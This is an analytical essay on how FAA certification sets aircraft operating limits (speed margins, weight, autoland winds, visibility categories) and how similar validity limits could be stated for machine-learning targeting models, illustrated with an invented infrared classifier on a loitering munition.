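# Aircraft flight manual limits as a model for limits on learned targeting models

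## What flight manual limits are and why targeting models might need them

An airplane flight manual (AFM) contains the operating limits, procedures and performance data for a type of aircraft. The manufacturer writes it, and the aviation authority approves it (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA). Crews must obey the limits, which cover matters such as speed, weight, balance, engine power and flight into icing.

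A targeting model is software trained on examples to detect or classify possible military targets in sensor data, such as images from a drone's camera. Like an aircraft, it works well in some conditions and badly in others. Aircraft crews receive an approved statement of where the boundary lies. Whether a targeting model could come with a similar statement depends on the steps aviation uses to set these limits and what each step would require of trained software.

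### The type certificate and the manual

The limits start with the type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. *How it Works* (2026), the FAA's public guide to certification, divides the process into seven phases. Early on, the FAA sets the certification basis, the rules this design has to meet. The manufacturer then drafts plans for showing compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. Ground and flight tests come later. The FAA issues the certificate once it has verified that the design meets every requirement, and by then the manufacturer has also finalized the flight manual.

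Federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, require the FAA to find that the design meets the applicable airworthiness rules, or that other factors make up for any rule it misses and give an equivalent level of safety. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The same regulations include the operating limitations in the type certificate along with the design, so the approval covers the aircraft only when it is flown within those limits.

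If an aircraft has a novel or unusual design feature for which existing regulations lack adequate safety standards, the FAA prescribes special conditions that must establish the same level of safety as the regulations. A trained model that classifies targets would be novel in nearly every respect, so an authority certifying one would probably spend most of its effort developing similar conditions.

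The FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012) is guidance for manufacturers of transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners. It describes the airplane flight manual (AFM) as containing the information the crew needs to operate the airplane at the level of safety that its certification basis establishes.

The limitations section comes first. The FAA says a limitation establishes "the approved bounds of operation of the airplane or its systems". The section lists maximum weights, center-of-gravity limits, airspeeds, engine and fuel limits, the loads the airframe may bear in maneuvers, the permitted kinds of operation, and the minimum crew. The procedures section gives step-by-step methods for normal flight, for failures of a system or component, and for emergencies that call for immediate action. The performance section contains data on how much runway the airplane needs, how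 steeply it climbs, and how slowly it can fly before the wing stalls and loses lift.

A light aircraft's flight manual contains performance data, which predict how the airplane will behave, and limitations, which set bounds on how it may be operated. *Flight Manuals and Other Documents*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, includes a sample chart of stall speeds for different weights, bank angles and flap settings. At 2,170 pounds, in a 20-degree bank with 40 degrees of flap, the airspeed indicator will read 44 knots when the wing stalls. Pilots use this prediction for planning. The chart also marks the airplane's maximum weight, 2,440 pounds, which is a limitation. A pilot who loads the airplane beyond that weight has left the approved range, even if extending the chart's lines would seem to give a usable stall speed.

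Some limits depend on a second condition. The yellow arc on an airspeed indicator marks speeds that the pilot may use only in smooth air, and then with caution. The red line above it marks the never-exceed speed, beyond which the structure could be damaged.

US regulation 14 CFR 91.9, *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements*, forbids operating a civil aircraft without complying with the operating limitations in its approved manual, markings and placards.

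Despite the AFM's legal weight, pilots of modern airliners use other manuals more. As aircraft grew more complex, manufacturers moved checklists and system descriptions into separate operating manuals, and the FAA now wants the AFM to contain as little material as practicable. The remaining material ties the way an airplane is used to the way it was designed. In a draft revision of its guidance, also titled *Airplane Flight Manual*, the agency observes that safety benefits when the manual agrees with the assumptions behind the design. For example, engineers assumed a certain weight when they sized the wing, and the manual limits the airplane to that weight. A targeting model also rests on assumptions, but many of them are implicit in a collection of pictures and have never been written down.

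### How a targeting model learns and how it errs

A hypothetical example is an infrared model on a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. The model labels each vehicle in the thermal image "tracked armor" or "not tracked armor". The first label covers tanks and tracked infantry carriers. The second covers trucks, buses, tractors and bulldozers, even though bulldozers have tracks. All figures given for this model are invented too.

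To build it, a developer would gather many thousands of infrared images of vehicles, and people would mark each one with the correct label. The program is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations controlled by a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer passes an image through the chain, compares the resulting score with the human label, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this until the scores mostly agree with the labels. The developer then fixes the numbers and picks a threshold score above which the program labels a vehicle "tracked armor".

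No one in this process specifies that a tank has a turret or a hot engine deck. The network can use whatever separates the two groups in the training images, including things that have nothing to do with vehicles. If most of the tanks were photographed in open fields and most of the trucks on roads, the field itself may raise the score. More examples help if they vary, and developers now draw them from war. Hale reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026) that the firm Enabled Intelligence is set to train models for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine, but all of that footage shows one country's terrain.

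The invented model can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a tank, or it can label a bus as tracked armor. The second error is a misidentification, and the misidentification rate is the share of non-targets that the model labels as targets under stated conditions:

misidentification rate = non-targets labeled as targets ÷ all non-targets presented to the model

The threshold trades one error against the other. If the developer raises it, fewer buses pass for armor and more tanks slip by.

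The chance that a given "tracked armor" label is wrong depends on how much civilian traffic shares the road with the armor, as well as on the model's misidentification rate. Suppose a model mislabels 2 percent of other vehicles as tracked armor and correctly labels 90 percent of real armor. If it meets 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are armored, it produces 45 correct "tracked armor" labels and 19 false ones, so 30 percent of those labels are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are armored, it produces 9 correct labels and about 20 false ones, so more than two thirds are wrong, even though the misidentification rate is still 2 percent. An operator who reads that rate as the chance that a label is wrong could make a mistake with serious consequences.

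### Why a tested error rate holds only for conditions like those tested

A developer measures the rate by running the model on labeled images that it did not train on. The result is an average over whatever mixture of conditions those images happen to contain. If a share p₁ of the non-targets appears in one condition, where the rate is r₁, a share p₂ in another, where it is r₂, and so on, the overall rate R is

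R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Suppose nine tenths of the invented model's test images show vehicles in clear air, where it mislabels 1 percent of non-targets, and one tenth show them in haze, where it mislabels 11 percent. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2 percent. A unit then takes the munition to a river valley where half of the traffic is in haze. The rate there is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 11, or 6 percent. The software is identical, but it mislabels non-targets at three times the rate the unit would expect from the test report.

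Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The valley is a mild case because the rates for clear air and haze both still hold, so anyone who knows them can calculate the new average. Snow-covered ground would be worse if the test images contained none, because the formula would need a rate for snow and there would be none to use. The model would still produce labels, some perhaps with very high scores, because a network's score reflects patterns in its training images and does not reliably indicate when a scene is unfamiliar.

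An engineer can use the physics of structures and airflow to estimate how a wing will behave a little beyond the last test point, and the estimate is usually decent. The developer of a neural network has no comparable theory for predicting how much haze would make the model misclassify a bus as a tank. Almost all the evidence comes from tests, so the case for recording what they covered is, if anything, stronger for the model than for the wing.

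A validity limit would serve as that record. It is a stated bound on the conditions in which a targeting model's tested error rate can be relied on. For the infrared model, the limits cover visibility, range, viewing angle and background. Haze and fog weaken the heat signal before it reaches the camera. At long range, a vehicle covers only a few pixels. From directly overhead, the hull may hide the tracks. Ground heated by the sun all day can be as warm as the vehicle parked on it, which leaves little contrast.

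A table of a targeting model's misidentification rates by condition would resemble the stall-speed chart, because a user could look up the current conditions and see what to expect. The model's validity limits would resemble the maximum weight, because they mark where the table ends. The likeness is imperfect, since a model used outside its validity limits may still label every vehicle correctly, though the operator no longer has grounds to expect it to.

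### Where armed forces use such models in 2026

This matters in practice because targeting models are common. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine.

One Ukrainian system comes close to the invented example. The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1 is a small attack drone whose onboard computer takes over steering for the last 500 meters of flight. Its neural network draws on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, light armor, tanks and flying objects, and dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In the test flight that NPR watched, a pilot selected the target, a dilapidated car with a company employee at the wheel. The drone locked on, and the pilot let go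 of the controls. The drone followed the car as it would have followed a military vehicle, and the pilot alone had judged that it was the thing to hit.

DroneXL (2026) reported in July that Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's guidance modules every month.

American forces use AI at a different level, in software that helps staff find and choose targets across a whole theater of war. The main US system is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal program of record in March 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also gives AI partial credit for the pace of the first day.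 But Maven is a command and intelligence platform, and the number of strikes reflects the speed of the whole platform, including the people who use it. That number can't be used to work out how often any one model mislabels a vehicle, or in what weather it does so.

For the Ukrainian drone, people still choose the targets, so a mislabeled bus will get a second look today, but that safeguard weakens as the pace rises. The former officials in O'Connor's account thought the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. There is also pressure to remove people. CSIS puts the crew behind a single first-person-view drone strike at three to six people, and sees software as the only way to reduce that number. How far the removal has gone is less clear. The CSIS paper says in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end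 autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. On either reading, targeting depends increasingly on the label, and whoever relies on it needs to know when its error rate applies.

### From a design to a limit that people obey

Aviation sets its limits through six tasks, and the infrared model would need its own version of each. The first is to choose the conditions in which to state the limits. Aircraft designers have long experience with speed and weight, but for the model, visibility, range, viewing angle and background are only a reasonable first guess. The second is to test the model by presenting targets and non-targets across those conditions and counting the errors. The third is to use the results to decide how much haze and what range in meters to allow, and how large a margin to leave between each limit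 and the point beyond which there is no supporting evidence.

The fourth task is to write the values down so that a tired operator cannot misread them. The fifth is to make them binding, which requires an authority that accepts the test evidence and issues the limits, and a rule that commanders must follow. In the United States, that rule would probably have to fit under DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The last task is to revise the limits after an accident, after the developer retrains the model, or after the enemy changes tactics, for example by parking tanks beside warm buildings.

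## How certification tests become limits on speed, weight and weather

An operating limitation comes from some mixture of rules, calculation and test flying. Maximum speed depends heavily on calculation, because it would be dangerous to find the speed at which a wing starts to fail by flying the aircraft. Maximum weight is the lowest of several tested figures. Wind limits for automatic landing come mostly from computer simulation, which the manufacturer checks against a much smaller number of real landings.

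The rules for airliners and other transport category airplanes are in the eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards* (2026). They set few limits outright. Typically, a rule requires the manufacturer to establish several values by test or analysis, and forbids any limit beyond any one of them. The manufacturer may choose a tighter limit.

### Speed: working back from a dive

An airliner's manual gives a maximum operating limit speed, VMO, which crews may not deliberately exceed in climb, cruise or descent. At high altitude the limit is instead a Mach number, MMO (the airplane's speed divided by the local speed of sound). To find these values, engineers first choose a design cruising speed, VC, with its Mach counterpart MC. They then work out a design dive speed, VD or MD, which is the speed the airplane might reach if something upset it during cruise.

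The eCFR's *Design airspeeds* (2026) lets the manufacturer set the gap between VC and VD in either of two ways. The manufacturer can make VC no more than 0.8 times VD, or it can calculate how much speed the airplane might gain by accident in a prescribed upset and in rough air, and use the larger gain as the gap.

The upset starts in steady flight at VC. The nose drops, and the airplane flies for 20 seconds along a path 7.5 degrees below its original one. The pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g, so the wings carry 1.5 times the airplane's weight. Engineers must assume the engines keep producing thrust until the pull-up begins. After that, they may assume the pilot cuts the power and extends the speed brakes. They may calculate the speed gain without flying the maneuver if their aerodynamic data are reliable or conservative.

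The rough-air margin has to allow for gusts, jet streams, cold fronts, instrument errors and small differences between airframes. At altitudes where the effects of near-sonic airflow limit MC, the margin must be at least Mach 0.07. A manufacturer can justify a smaller margin with a detailed analysis, but never less than Mach 0.05.

Take an invented twin-engine jet with a VC of 340 knots. This is an equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would press on the airframe as hard as the actual speed does in thinner air. At 20,000 feet the jet is really moving at 466 knots. On a slope of 7.5 degrees, gravity adds

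speed gained = g × sin 7.5° × time = 9.81 × 0.1305 × 20 ≈ 25.6 meters per second, or 50 knots

The true figure would be slightly lower, because drag grows as the airplane speeds up. The jet is now moving at 516 knots and has dropped about 2,200 feet into denser air, where that speed corresponds to an equivalent airspeed of 390 knots. If the speed brakes prevent any further gain in speed during the pull-up, and rough air would add less than 50 knots, VD is 390 knots. The simple 0.8 rule would have given 340 ÷ 0.8, or 425 knots, and the manufacturer would have had to build a stronger airplane for no operational benefit.

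Higher up, suppose MC is 0.82 and the same dive adds only 0.06 to the Mach number, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. The minimum rough-air margin of 0.07 is larger, so MD is 0.89. On real airplanes, the upset typically determines VD and gusts typically determine MD, according to the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020).

VMO may not be higher than VC, so the jet's VMO can be at most 340 knots. It must also be at least the calculated 50 knots below VDF, the highest speed that test pilots demonstrate in a dive. If they stop at 380 knots because the tail has begun to shake, VMO can be at most 330 knots. The pilots also check handling as the jet speeds up. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), any tendency to pitch, roll or yaw must be mild and easy to control, and the force needed on the elevator control must not drop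 suddenly near VDF.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the structure to be free of flutter and related instabilities at all speeds and altitudes up to VD and MD, enlarged by 15 percent in equivalent airspeed. Flutter is a vibration in which the airflow adds energy to the structure's motion, and it can destroy a wing or tail in seconds. For the invented jet, the enlarged range extends to 390 × 1.15, or about 449 knots. The same enlargement at a fixed altitude would extend it to Mach 1.02, but the rule allows the manufacturer to stop at Mach 1.0 when MD is below that.

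| Speed of the invented jet | Equivalent airspeed (knots) | Mach number | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible VMO/MMO | 340 | 0.82 | May not exceed VC/MC |
| VD/MD | 390 | 0.89 | Upset at lower altitudes, rough air at higher ones |
| Required freedom from flutter | 449 | 1.0 | 15 percent beyond VD/MD, with a Mach cap |

The FAA expects manufacturers to cover the enlarged range mainly by analysis (*Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes*, 2024), and nobody flies the jet at 449 knots. In ground tests, engineers measure the airframe's stiffness and how it vibrates. They can also test flexible models in wind tunnels and fly the aircraft up to its design speeds. For the last 59 knots, they therefore rely on a calculation that they have checked against measurements at lower speeds.

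The size of this margin partly reflects its history. The American flutter rule of 1931 gave no number and only forbade signs of flutter or appreciable vibration. In the mid-1940s, after research by the Army Air Corps, regulators introduced a safety factor of 1.2 on airspeed. Later revisions added the present 15 percent and a long list of failures for which the airplane must also remain stable, including a broken engine support, the loss of two hydraulic systems, and ice. The required speed range is smaller for these failures. At low altitude it extends to the higher of VD and 1.15 times VC, which is 391 knots for the invented jet.

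### Disputes over the speed margin

Specialists still argue about what the margin should contain. The working group behind the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee report included manufacturers, aviation authorities and pilots. The manufacturers held that they should not have to add instrument errors and production differences to the speed gained in the upset. They argued that the maneuver was already severe and that no transport airplane in service had shown a lack of structural integrity because these were left out, even after large accidental overspeeds. Structures experts from the authorities replied that a calculation that omits such errors may not meet the rule's requirement to be "reliable or conservative".

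They compromised on instruments. A manufacturer may ignore the error caused by how the airspeed system is installed if it is under 3 knots, but otherwise must count all of it. They wrote no guidance on differences between airframes and recommended returning to the subject later. One difficulty was that manufacturers choose the design speeds long before they have flown one airplane or measured how much a hundred of them vary. The developer of a targeting model would face a similar question, because the cameras feeding identical copies of the model would differ.

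The group's main problem was a newer one, software on some jets that raises the nose when they go too fast and that the pilot cannot override. With the software working, test pilots may be unable to reach the VDF that the rules require. The manufacturers proposed only a limited check of handling beyond the speeds the software permits, arguing that the tests were dangerous and that gusts strong enough to push a protected airplane that far were rare. The FAA's specialist disagreed, arguing that such gusts could still happen in service and that it was better to take the risk in a controlled test. The group finally recommended letting manufacturers disable or modify the protection for these tests. It also recommended a steeper upset, 15 degrees below the original path, for calculating the design dive speed of protected airplanes.

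Protection software can also reduce the margin. According to special conditions published in the Federal Register, Gulfstream proposed a smaller gap between VC and VD for its GVII-G400 business jet because the high-speed protection prevents the airplane from performing the standard upset. An authority might similarly allow a loitering munition wider limits if a separate device blocked an attack whenever the image was too poor. It would then want tests of the model with the device switched off, since the device could fail.

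### Weight and balance: the lowest figure governs

An airplane has several maximum weights, among them one for takeoff, one for landing, and one for the loaded airplane without fuel. Part 25 of the eCFR forbids the manufacturer to set any of them above the highest weight it has selected, the highest at which the airplane meets the structural and flight requirements, or the highest at which it meets the noise rules:

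maximum weight = the smallest of (W selected, W structure, W flight, W noise)

The structural weight limit reflects the loads on the wing in gusts and maneuvers and on the landing gear at touchdown, and it hardly depends on the weather. Climb performance, however, depends heavily on the weather because engines produce less thrust in hot or thin air.

The critical case for climbing is an engine failure at takeoff. Once the wheels are up, a twin-engine airplane must still be able to climb at a gradient of 2.4 percent, or 24 feet for every 1,000 feet forward. Three-engine airplanes need 2.7 percent and four-engine airplanes 3.0. The manufacturer has to show this at every weight, altitude and temperature within the airplane's operational limits, with the load in the least favorable position. For shallow climbs,

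climb gradient ≈ thrust ÷ weight − drag ÷ lift

Suppose the working engine of the invented jet gives 20,000 pounds of thrust at a cool airport by the sea, and lift is 12 times drag. The climb requirement is then 0.024 = 20,000 ÷ W − 1/12, which gives a maximum weight W of about 186,000 pounds. If the structure can support only 175,000 pounds, structure sets the limit. At a hot airport in the mountains, the same engine gives 17,000 pounds of thrust, and the weight that meets the climb requirement falls to about 158,000 pounds, so climb sets the limit there. The crew therefore reads the maximum takeoff weight from a chart, using the airport's altitude and temperature.

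Controllability mostly limits where the weight may sit. If the center of gravity is too far forward, the elevator must push harder to raise the nose, and eventually it reaches the end of its travel. If the center of gravity is too far back, the airplane loses its tendency to return to a steady speed, and small movements of the controls have large effects. Engineers give the center of gravity as a percentage of the distance from the front to the back of an average section of the wing. Suppose they have proven the invented jet's structure for positions from 10 to 36 percent, but test pilots find that the airplane meets the flight requirements only from 12 to 33 percent. The approved range can then be no wider than 12 to 33 percent. Pilots plot the loaded airplane's weight and center of gravity as a point on a chart, and the point must fall inside the approved outline.

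The most restrictive limit governs because each limit protects against a different accident. A strong wing does not help an airplane that cannot climb over the hill at the end of the runway. The infrared model similarly makes two kinds of error. If it rarely misses tanks at 3,000 meters but often mislabels buses there, the error rate on buses has to set the range limit.

Manufacturers fly only some combinations of weight and balance. Part 25 lets them use calculations based on test results if the calculations are equally accurate. They must investigate each probable combination only if they cannot reasonably infer compliance from the ones they have tried.

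An old provision still in Part 25 shows how much a weight limit depends on evidence. Operators of the Douglas DC-3, a propeller airliner of the 1930s, could apply to raise its maximum weight from 25,200 pounds to as much as 26,900. They had to establish the new weight under the stricter transport category performance rules and show that the structure could support it. An operator whose airplane already met these requirements could have gained up to 1,700 pounds of capacity through tests and paperwork.

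### Allowing for ordinary crews and worn parts

A test pilot in a new airplane will usually outperform an airline crew in an old one, so Part 25 corrects for this before the results reach the manual. Crews of average skill must be able to carry out the procedures consistently, and stopping distances must be based on brakes worn to their limit. The takeoff distance on a dry runway is the longer of the distance with an engine failure and 115 percent of the distance with all engines running.

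Takeoff data may count no more than half of a headwind, which helps the airplane, and must count at least one and a half times a tailwind, which hurts it. A reported 20-knot headwind therefore counts as at most 10 knots, and a 10-knot tailwind as at least 15. For clearing obstacles after takeoff, the manufacturer also subtracts 0.8 percentage points from the climb gradient that a twin-engine airplane achieved.

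The infrared model's test results would need similar corrections. A developer would probably run the tests with a clean lens and a freshly calibrated camera, but the munition might spend months in a truck before launch.

### Temperature, altitude and kinds of operation

Under section 25.1527, the manufacturer must establish the most extreme air temperatures and altitudes at which the airplane may operate. Flight characteristics, structure, engines and equipment can each set these limits. If the invented jet's cabin can hold its pressure up to 43,000 feet, its engines run properly up to 42,000, and its emergency oxygen system works up to 41,000, the ceiling is 41,000 feet.

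A related rule, section 25.1533, covers the takeoff and landing data. Its limits for altitude, temperature, wind and runway slope are the extremes at which the manufacturer showed compliance. An airport at 9,000 feet may therefore be off limits only because the manufacturer's evidence stops at 8,000 feet, though the airplane might well be able to operate there. This rule is the closest match in Part 25 to a validity limit for a targeting model.

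Under section 25.1525, the kinds of operation allowed, such as flight at night, on instruments or into icing, depend on the category in which the airplane is eligible for certification and on its installed equipment. These limits rest on yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the airplane has the instruments for flying in cloud, rather than on a point on a curve. The infrared model would also need some entries of this kind, such as the exact type of camera that took the images the developer used in the tests.

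### Wind limits for automatic landing

An automatic landing system follows a radio beam down to the runway, raises the nose and puts the wheels on the ground. Its limits have more in common with those of a targeting model than a speed limit does, because the question is how often the system goes wrong under varying conditions. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which the agency issued in May 2026, contains these criteria for systems that land in very low visibility:

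| Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Touchdown before a point 200 feet past the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million |
| Touchdown more than 2,700 feet past the start of the runway | 1 in 1 million |
| Outer landing gear more than 70 feet from the centerline | 1 in 1 million |
| Descent rate at touchdown that reaches the structural limit | 1 in 1 million |
| Bank angle that creates a hazard, such as a wingtip touching the ground | 1 in 10 million |

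On a runway 150 feet wide, a wheel 70 feet from the centerline is 5 feet from the edge. Suppose the invented jet's outer gear is 12 feet from the middle of the airplane. The jet can then land up to 58 feet off the centerline before a wheel passes that 70-foot mark. If touchdown points follow a bell curve around the centerline, one landing in a million falls more than 4.9 standard deviations away. Keeping the chance of passing the mark to one in a million therefore requires a standard deviation of no more than 58 ÷ 4.9, or about 12 feet. But large errors may be more common in practice than a bell curve predicts, especially in strong gusts.

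No manufacturer could fly the millions of landings needed to observe such rare events, so engineers build a detailed simulation. It includes the autopilot, the radio beam, the landing gear, and the airflow between the wing and the ground. For each simulated landing, the computer randomly draws values for weight, balance, flap setting, approach speed, runway slope and wind, each with the frequency that engineers expect in service. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation. The engineers then examine where the simulated aircraft land.

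The winds need a realistic source. The FAA offers several models, one of which uses a sample of about 2,000 reports from British airlines' operations around the world. In that model, the average wind u at a height of z meters is

u = U × (0.43 × log₁₀ z + 0.57)

where U is the wind at 10 meters. If the wind is 20 knots at 10 meters, it is about 15.5 knots at 3 meters. The simulated airplane has to cope with this change in its last seconds of flight, and with turbulence as well. Engineers must also try awkward terrain, including a runway on a hilltop and one behind a 20-foot sea wall. A radar altimeter measures height above whatever ground is underneath, so a sudden step in the ground can mislead the system just before landing.

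The next step is a series of real landings in an airplane fitted with recording equipment. Engineers compare its path, descent rate and touchdown points with the simulator's results for the same conditions. They aim to test in the full winds used in the statistical analysis, typically at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind. Those winds may not occur during testing, so the FAA accepts the simulation as validated after at least four landings at 80 percent or more of the intended limit, if the manufacturer has made its best effort to find the full wind. For a 15-knot crosswind, that means at least four landings at 12 knots or more.

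When an operator wants to use the system in low visibility, the wind values from the statistical analysis go into the limitations section of the manual. The strongest winds the test airplane encountered go into the procedures section as demonstrated values, which do not bind the crew.

The one-in-a-million figures are averages over all the expected winds. A landing in a 15-knot crosswind is presumably riskier than the average, just as the infrared model does worse in haze than it does overall. The FAA therefore also wants the system to be robust near the wind values in the manual. It doesn't let a manufacturer claim a lower probability of a bad landing by arguing that pilots will seldom use the system. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse a high misidentification rate in snow because the munition rarely flies in winter.

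The guidance is unusually precise about how far a manufacturer may go beyond its flight tests in one variable, the height of the airport. If 10 to 15 test landings at one elevation agree with the simulation, the manual may list a higher one:

| Elevation of the flight tests (feet) | Highest elevation the manual may list (feet) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 8,000 |
| 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 11,000 | 11,000 |

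In these values, the listed elevation equals 5,500 feet plus half the tested elevation. Simulation can therefore raise the limit about 5,000 feet above the tested elevation for tests near sea level, but not at all for tests at 11,000 feet. The simulation must also cover air up to 40°C warmer than standard and pressure below standard, and the manufacturer should check that performance stays safe near the limits. So the FAA permits a limit beyond the tested conditions, but only in a variable whose effects engineers can calculate, and by an amount that shrinks as the air gets thinner.

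### Why the manual does not set the visibility minimum

The flight manual lists the low-visibility categories the aircraft is approved for. Operating rules and the operator's own approval, not the manual, set the minimum visibility in which an airline crew may land.

The FAA defines a Category II approach as one with a decision height below 150 feet but not below 100, and a runway visual range of at least 1,000 feet. The decision height is the height at which the pilot must climb away unless the required lights or markings are in sight. The runway visual range is the distance a pilot can see along the runway. Category III covers approaches with a lower decision height or none, or with a shorter visual range.

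To have a system approved for Category III, the manufacturer shows that it meets the landing criteria. The flight manual records this and lists the equipment that must be working. The FAA's sample wording for the manual adds that the provision "does not constitute operational approval for Category III use of this system."

The FAA grants operational approval to the airline. Section 91.189 of the federal rules, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, allows airlines to fly Category II and III operations only in accordance with their operations specifications, the document in which the FAA authorizes a particular airline's flying. Under an older FAA circular, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, the agency already approved an airline's minima by amending its operations specifications. One airline may therefore be allowed to land in fog when another, with identical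 jets and manuals, must divert.

This division even affects cockpit labels. The FAA advises against a display that reads "CAT III", because the crew, the operator or the runway may not qualify for that category on a given day. A label such as "LAND 3" describes only the state of the equipment.

Targeting models could use the same two layers. An approving authority might find the infrared model's error rate reliable down to 2 kilometers of visibility, and a commander whose operators were new to the model might require 4. The stricter figure would reflect the unit's training, and changing it would not require new tests of the model.

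### Why a few tests can cover a whole range

A manufacturer tests an airplane at a limited number of speeds, weights and temperatures, but the approval also covers the values in between. This interpolation works because of facts about aircraft that are easy to overlook.

Because engineers know the physics, they can write equations for lift, vibration and engine thrust, use the tests to correct the numbers in them, and then calculate the cases that nobody flew. Speed, weight, temperature and wind can also be measured with instruments in standard units, so the test crew and the airline crew mean the same thing by 15 knots of crosswind.

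Just as important, performance usually worsens steadily as conditions approach the limit. If more crosswind always makes a landing riskier, an acceptable result at 15 knots also covers 5 and 10 knots. With several variables, a test at the worst combination covers the milder ones. Engineers can test climb performance this way because they know the worst case is a heavy airplane in hot, thin air.

*Air ways jet airspeed limits*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, explains that Mach effects "do not turn on suddenly". A jet a few hundredths of a Mach above MMO still has its control margins, though its handling is somewhat less predictable.

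The flutter rule forbids a large and rapid loss of stability as the airplane approaches VD, and the handling rule forbids a sudden drop in control force near VDF. An airplane that suddenly lost both stability and control force at its limit would fail both rules, even if it had behaved perfectly up to that point.

Some aircraft are exceptions and need special treatment. The Boeing 747-8F freighter had a self-excited vibration that did not completely die out after a disturbance, though nonlinear effects in the airplane kept it from growing without limit. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the aircraft still classed this as an instability, which the ordinary flutter rule prohibits. Boeing proposed a control system that would move the outboard ailerons to reduce the vibration, though not eliminate it.

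None of this is as dependable for the infrared model. Range and viewing angle are easy to measure, but there is no unit for how confusing a background is. The model's errors also don't have to increase steadily with range. Suppose it mislabels 1 percent of buses at 1,000 meters and 1 percent at 2,000. At 1,500 meters the rate could be 8 percent if the wheels blur into a dark band that the network scores as a track. At 2,000 meters the bus is only a warm smudge, and that score drops again. Testing only at the longest range would miss the higher error rate at 1,500 meters, and so would drawing a straight line between the two tested points.

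An authority could borrow the wording of the flutter rule and forbid any large and rapid rise in the misidentification rate inside the approved range or just outside it. The developer has no equations that predict the network's errors, so it would have to show compliance with test images alone, at much closer intervals than an aircraft manufacturer needs.

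## Choosing the conditions in which a targeting model's limits are stated

The infrared model needs closely spaced tests, so each variable added to the limits multiplies the number of tests, and the limits can include only a few. A good variable is one that changes the error rate, that someone can measure before launch or in flight, and that the operator or commander can act on. Airspeed meets all three criteria for an airplane. Flying too fast damages the structure, a dial shows the speed, and the pilot can reduce thrust.

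Many variables are unsuitable for stating a limit, because they hardly affect what the model sees or can't be checked in time to act. Moonlight is easy to predict, and a commander can wait for a darker night, but it hardly alters a thermal camera's picture, because the camera records the heat that objects give off. Mud on a truck's wheels might alter the picture a good deal, because a cold band along the bottom of the truck could resemble a tank track, but nobody can inspect an unknown truck's wheels before launch. Blur in the last half-second of the weapon's dive may cause errors, and software can measure it, but by then it is too late to call off the attack.

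Variables like mud still matter in testing. The developer could include muddy trucks among the test vehicles so that the tested rate already reflects them, much as aircraft manufacturers allow for worn brakes.

### Candidates for the infrared model

| Candidate | How to measure it | Possible response | Place in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and software version | Part and version numbers, before launch | Load the tested version or hold the launch | Yes-or-no condition |
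| Range | Rangefinder or map position, in flight | Fly closer | Grid |
| Viewing angle | The munition's height and attitude, in flight | Climb, descend or circle | Grid |
| Visibility | Weather report, before launch | Wait or use another weapon | Grid |
| Thermal contrast | From the image, in flight | Come back at another hour | Check on the image |
| Background | Maps and recent photographs, before launch | Choose another place | Grid |
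| Target types and look-alikes | Reports on local vehicles, before launch | Keep away from farms and building sites | List of tested types |
| Civilian traffic | Observation of the road, before launch | Choose another hour or road | Commander's rule |
| Decoys and camouflage | Seldom possible | Very little | Stated gap in the tests |

The yes-or-no condition on the type of camera must also cover software, including the camera's own. Many thermal cameras automatically stretch the contrast of each picture, so an update to that function would change every image the network receives, even though the network itself had not changed.

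Range matters because it determines how many pixels a vehicle fills:

pixels along the vehicle = length ÷ (range × angle covered by one pixel)

A 7-meter vehicle seen from the side is 28 pixels long at 1,000 meters and about 9 at 3,000 if each pixel covers 0.25 milliradians (0.25 meters at a distance of 1,000 meters). A lens with twice the magnification would make the vehicle about 19 pixels long at 3,000 meters, so a range limit holds only for a particular lens.

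Visibility is a compromise because weather stations report it widely, but only for visible light. Fine smoke blocks visible light much more than thermal infrared, while the larger droplets in fog can block both. The model may do well in smoke with 2 kilometers of visibility and badly in fog with the same visibility, so the authority would have to base the limit on fog.

Thermal contrast, the temperature difference between a vehicle and its surroundings, better predicts what the camera will record. It often shrinks to almost nothing around dawn and dusk, when the vehicle and the ground reach the same temperature. A planner can avoid those hours but can't know the contrast in advance, because it also depends on sun, wind and whether the engine has been running.

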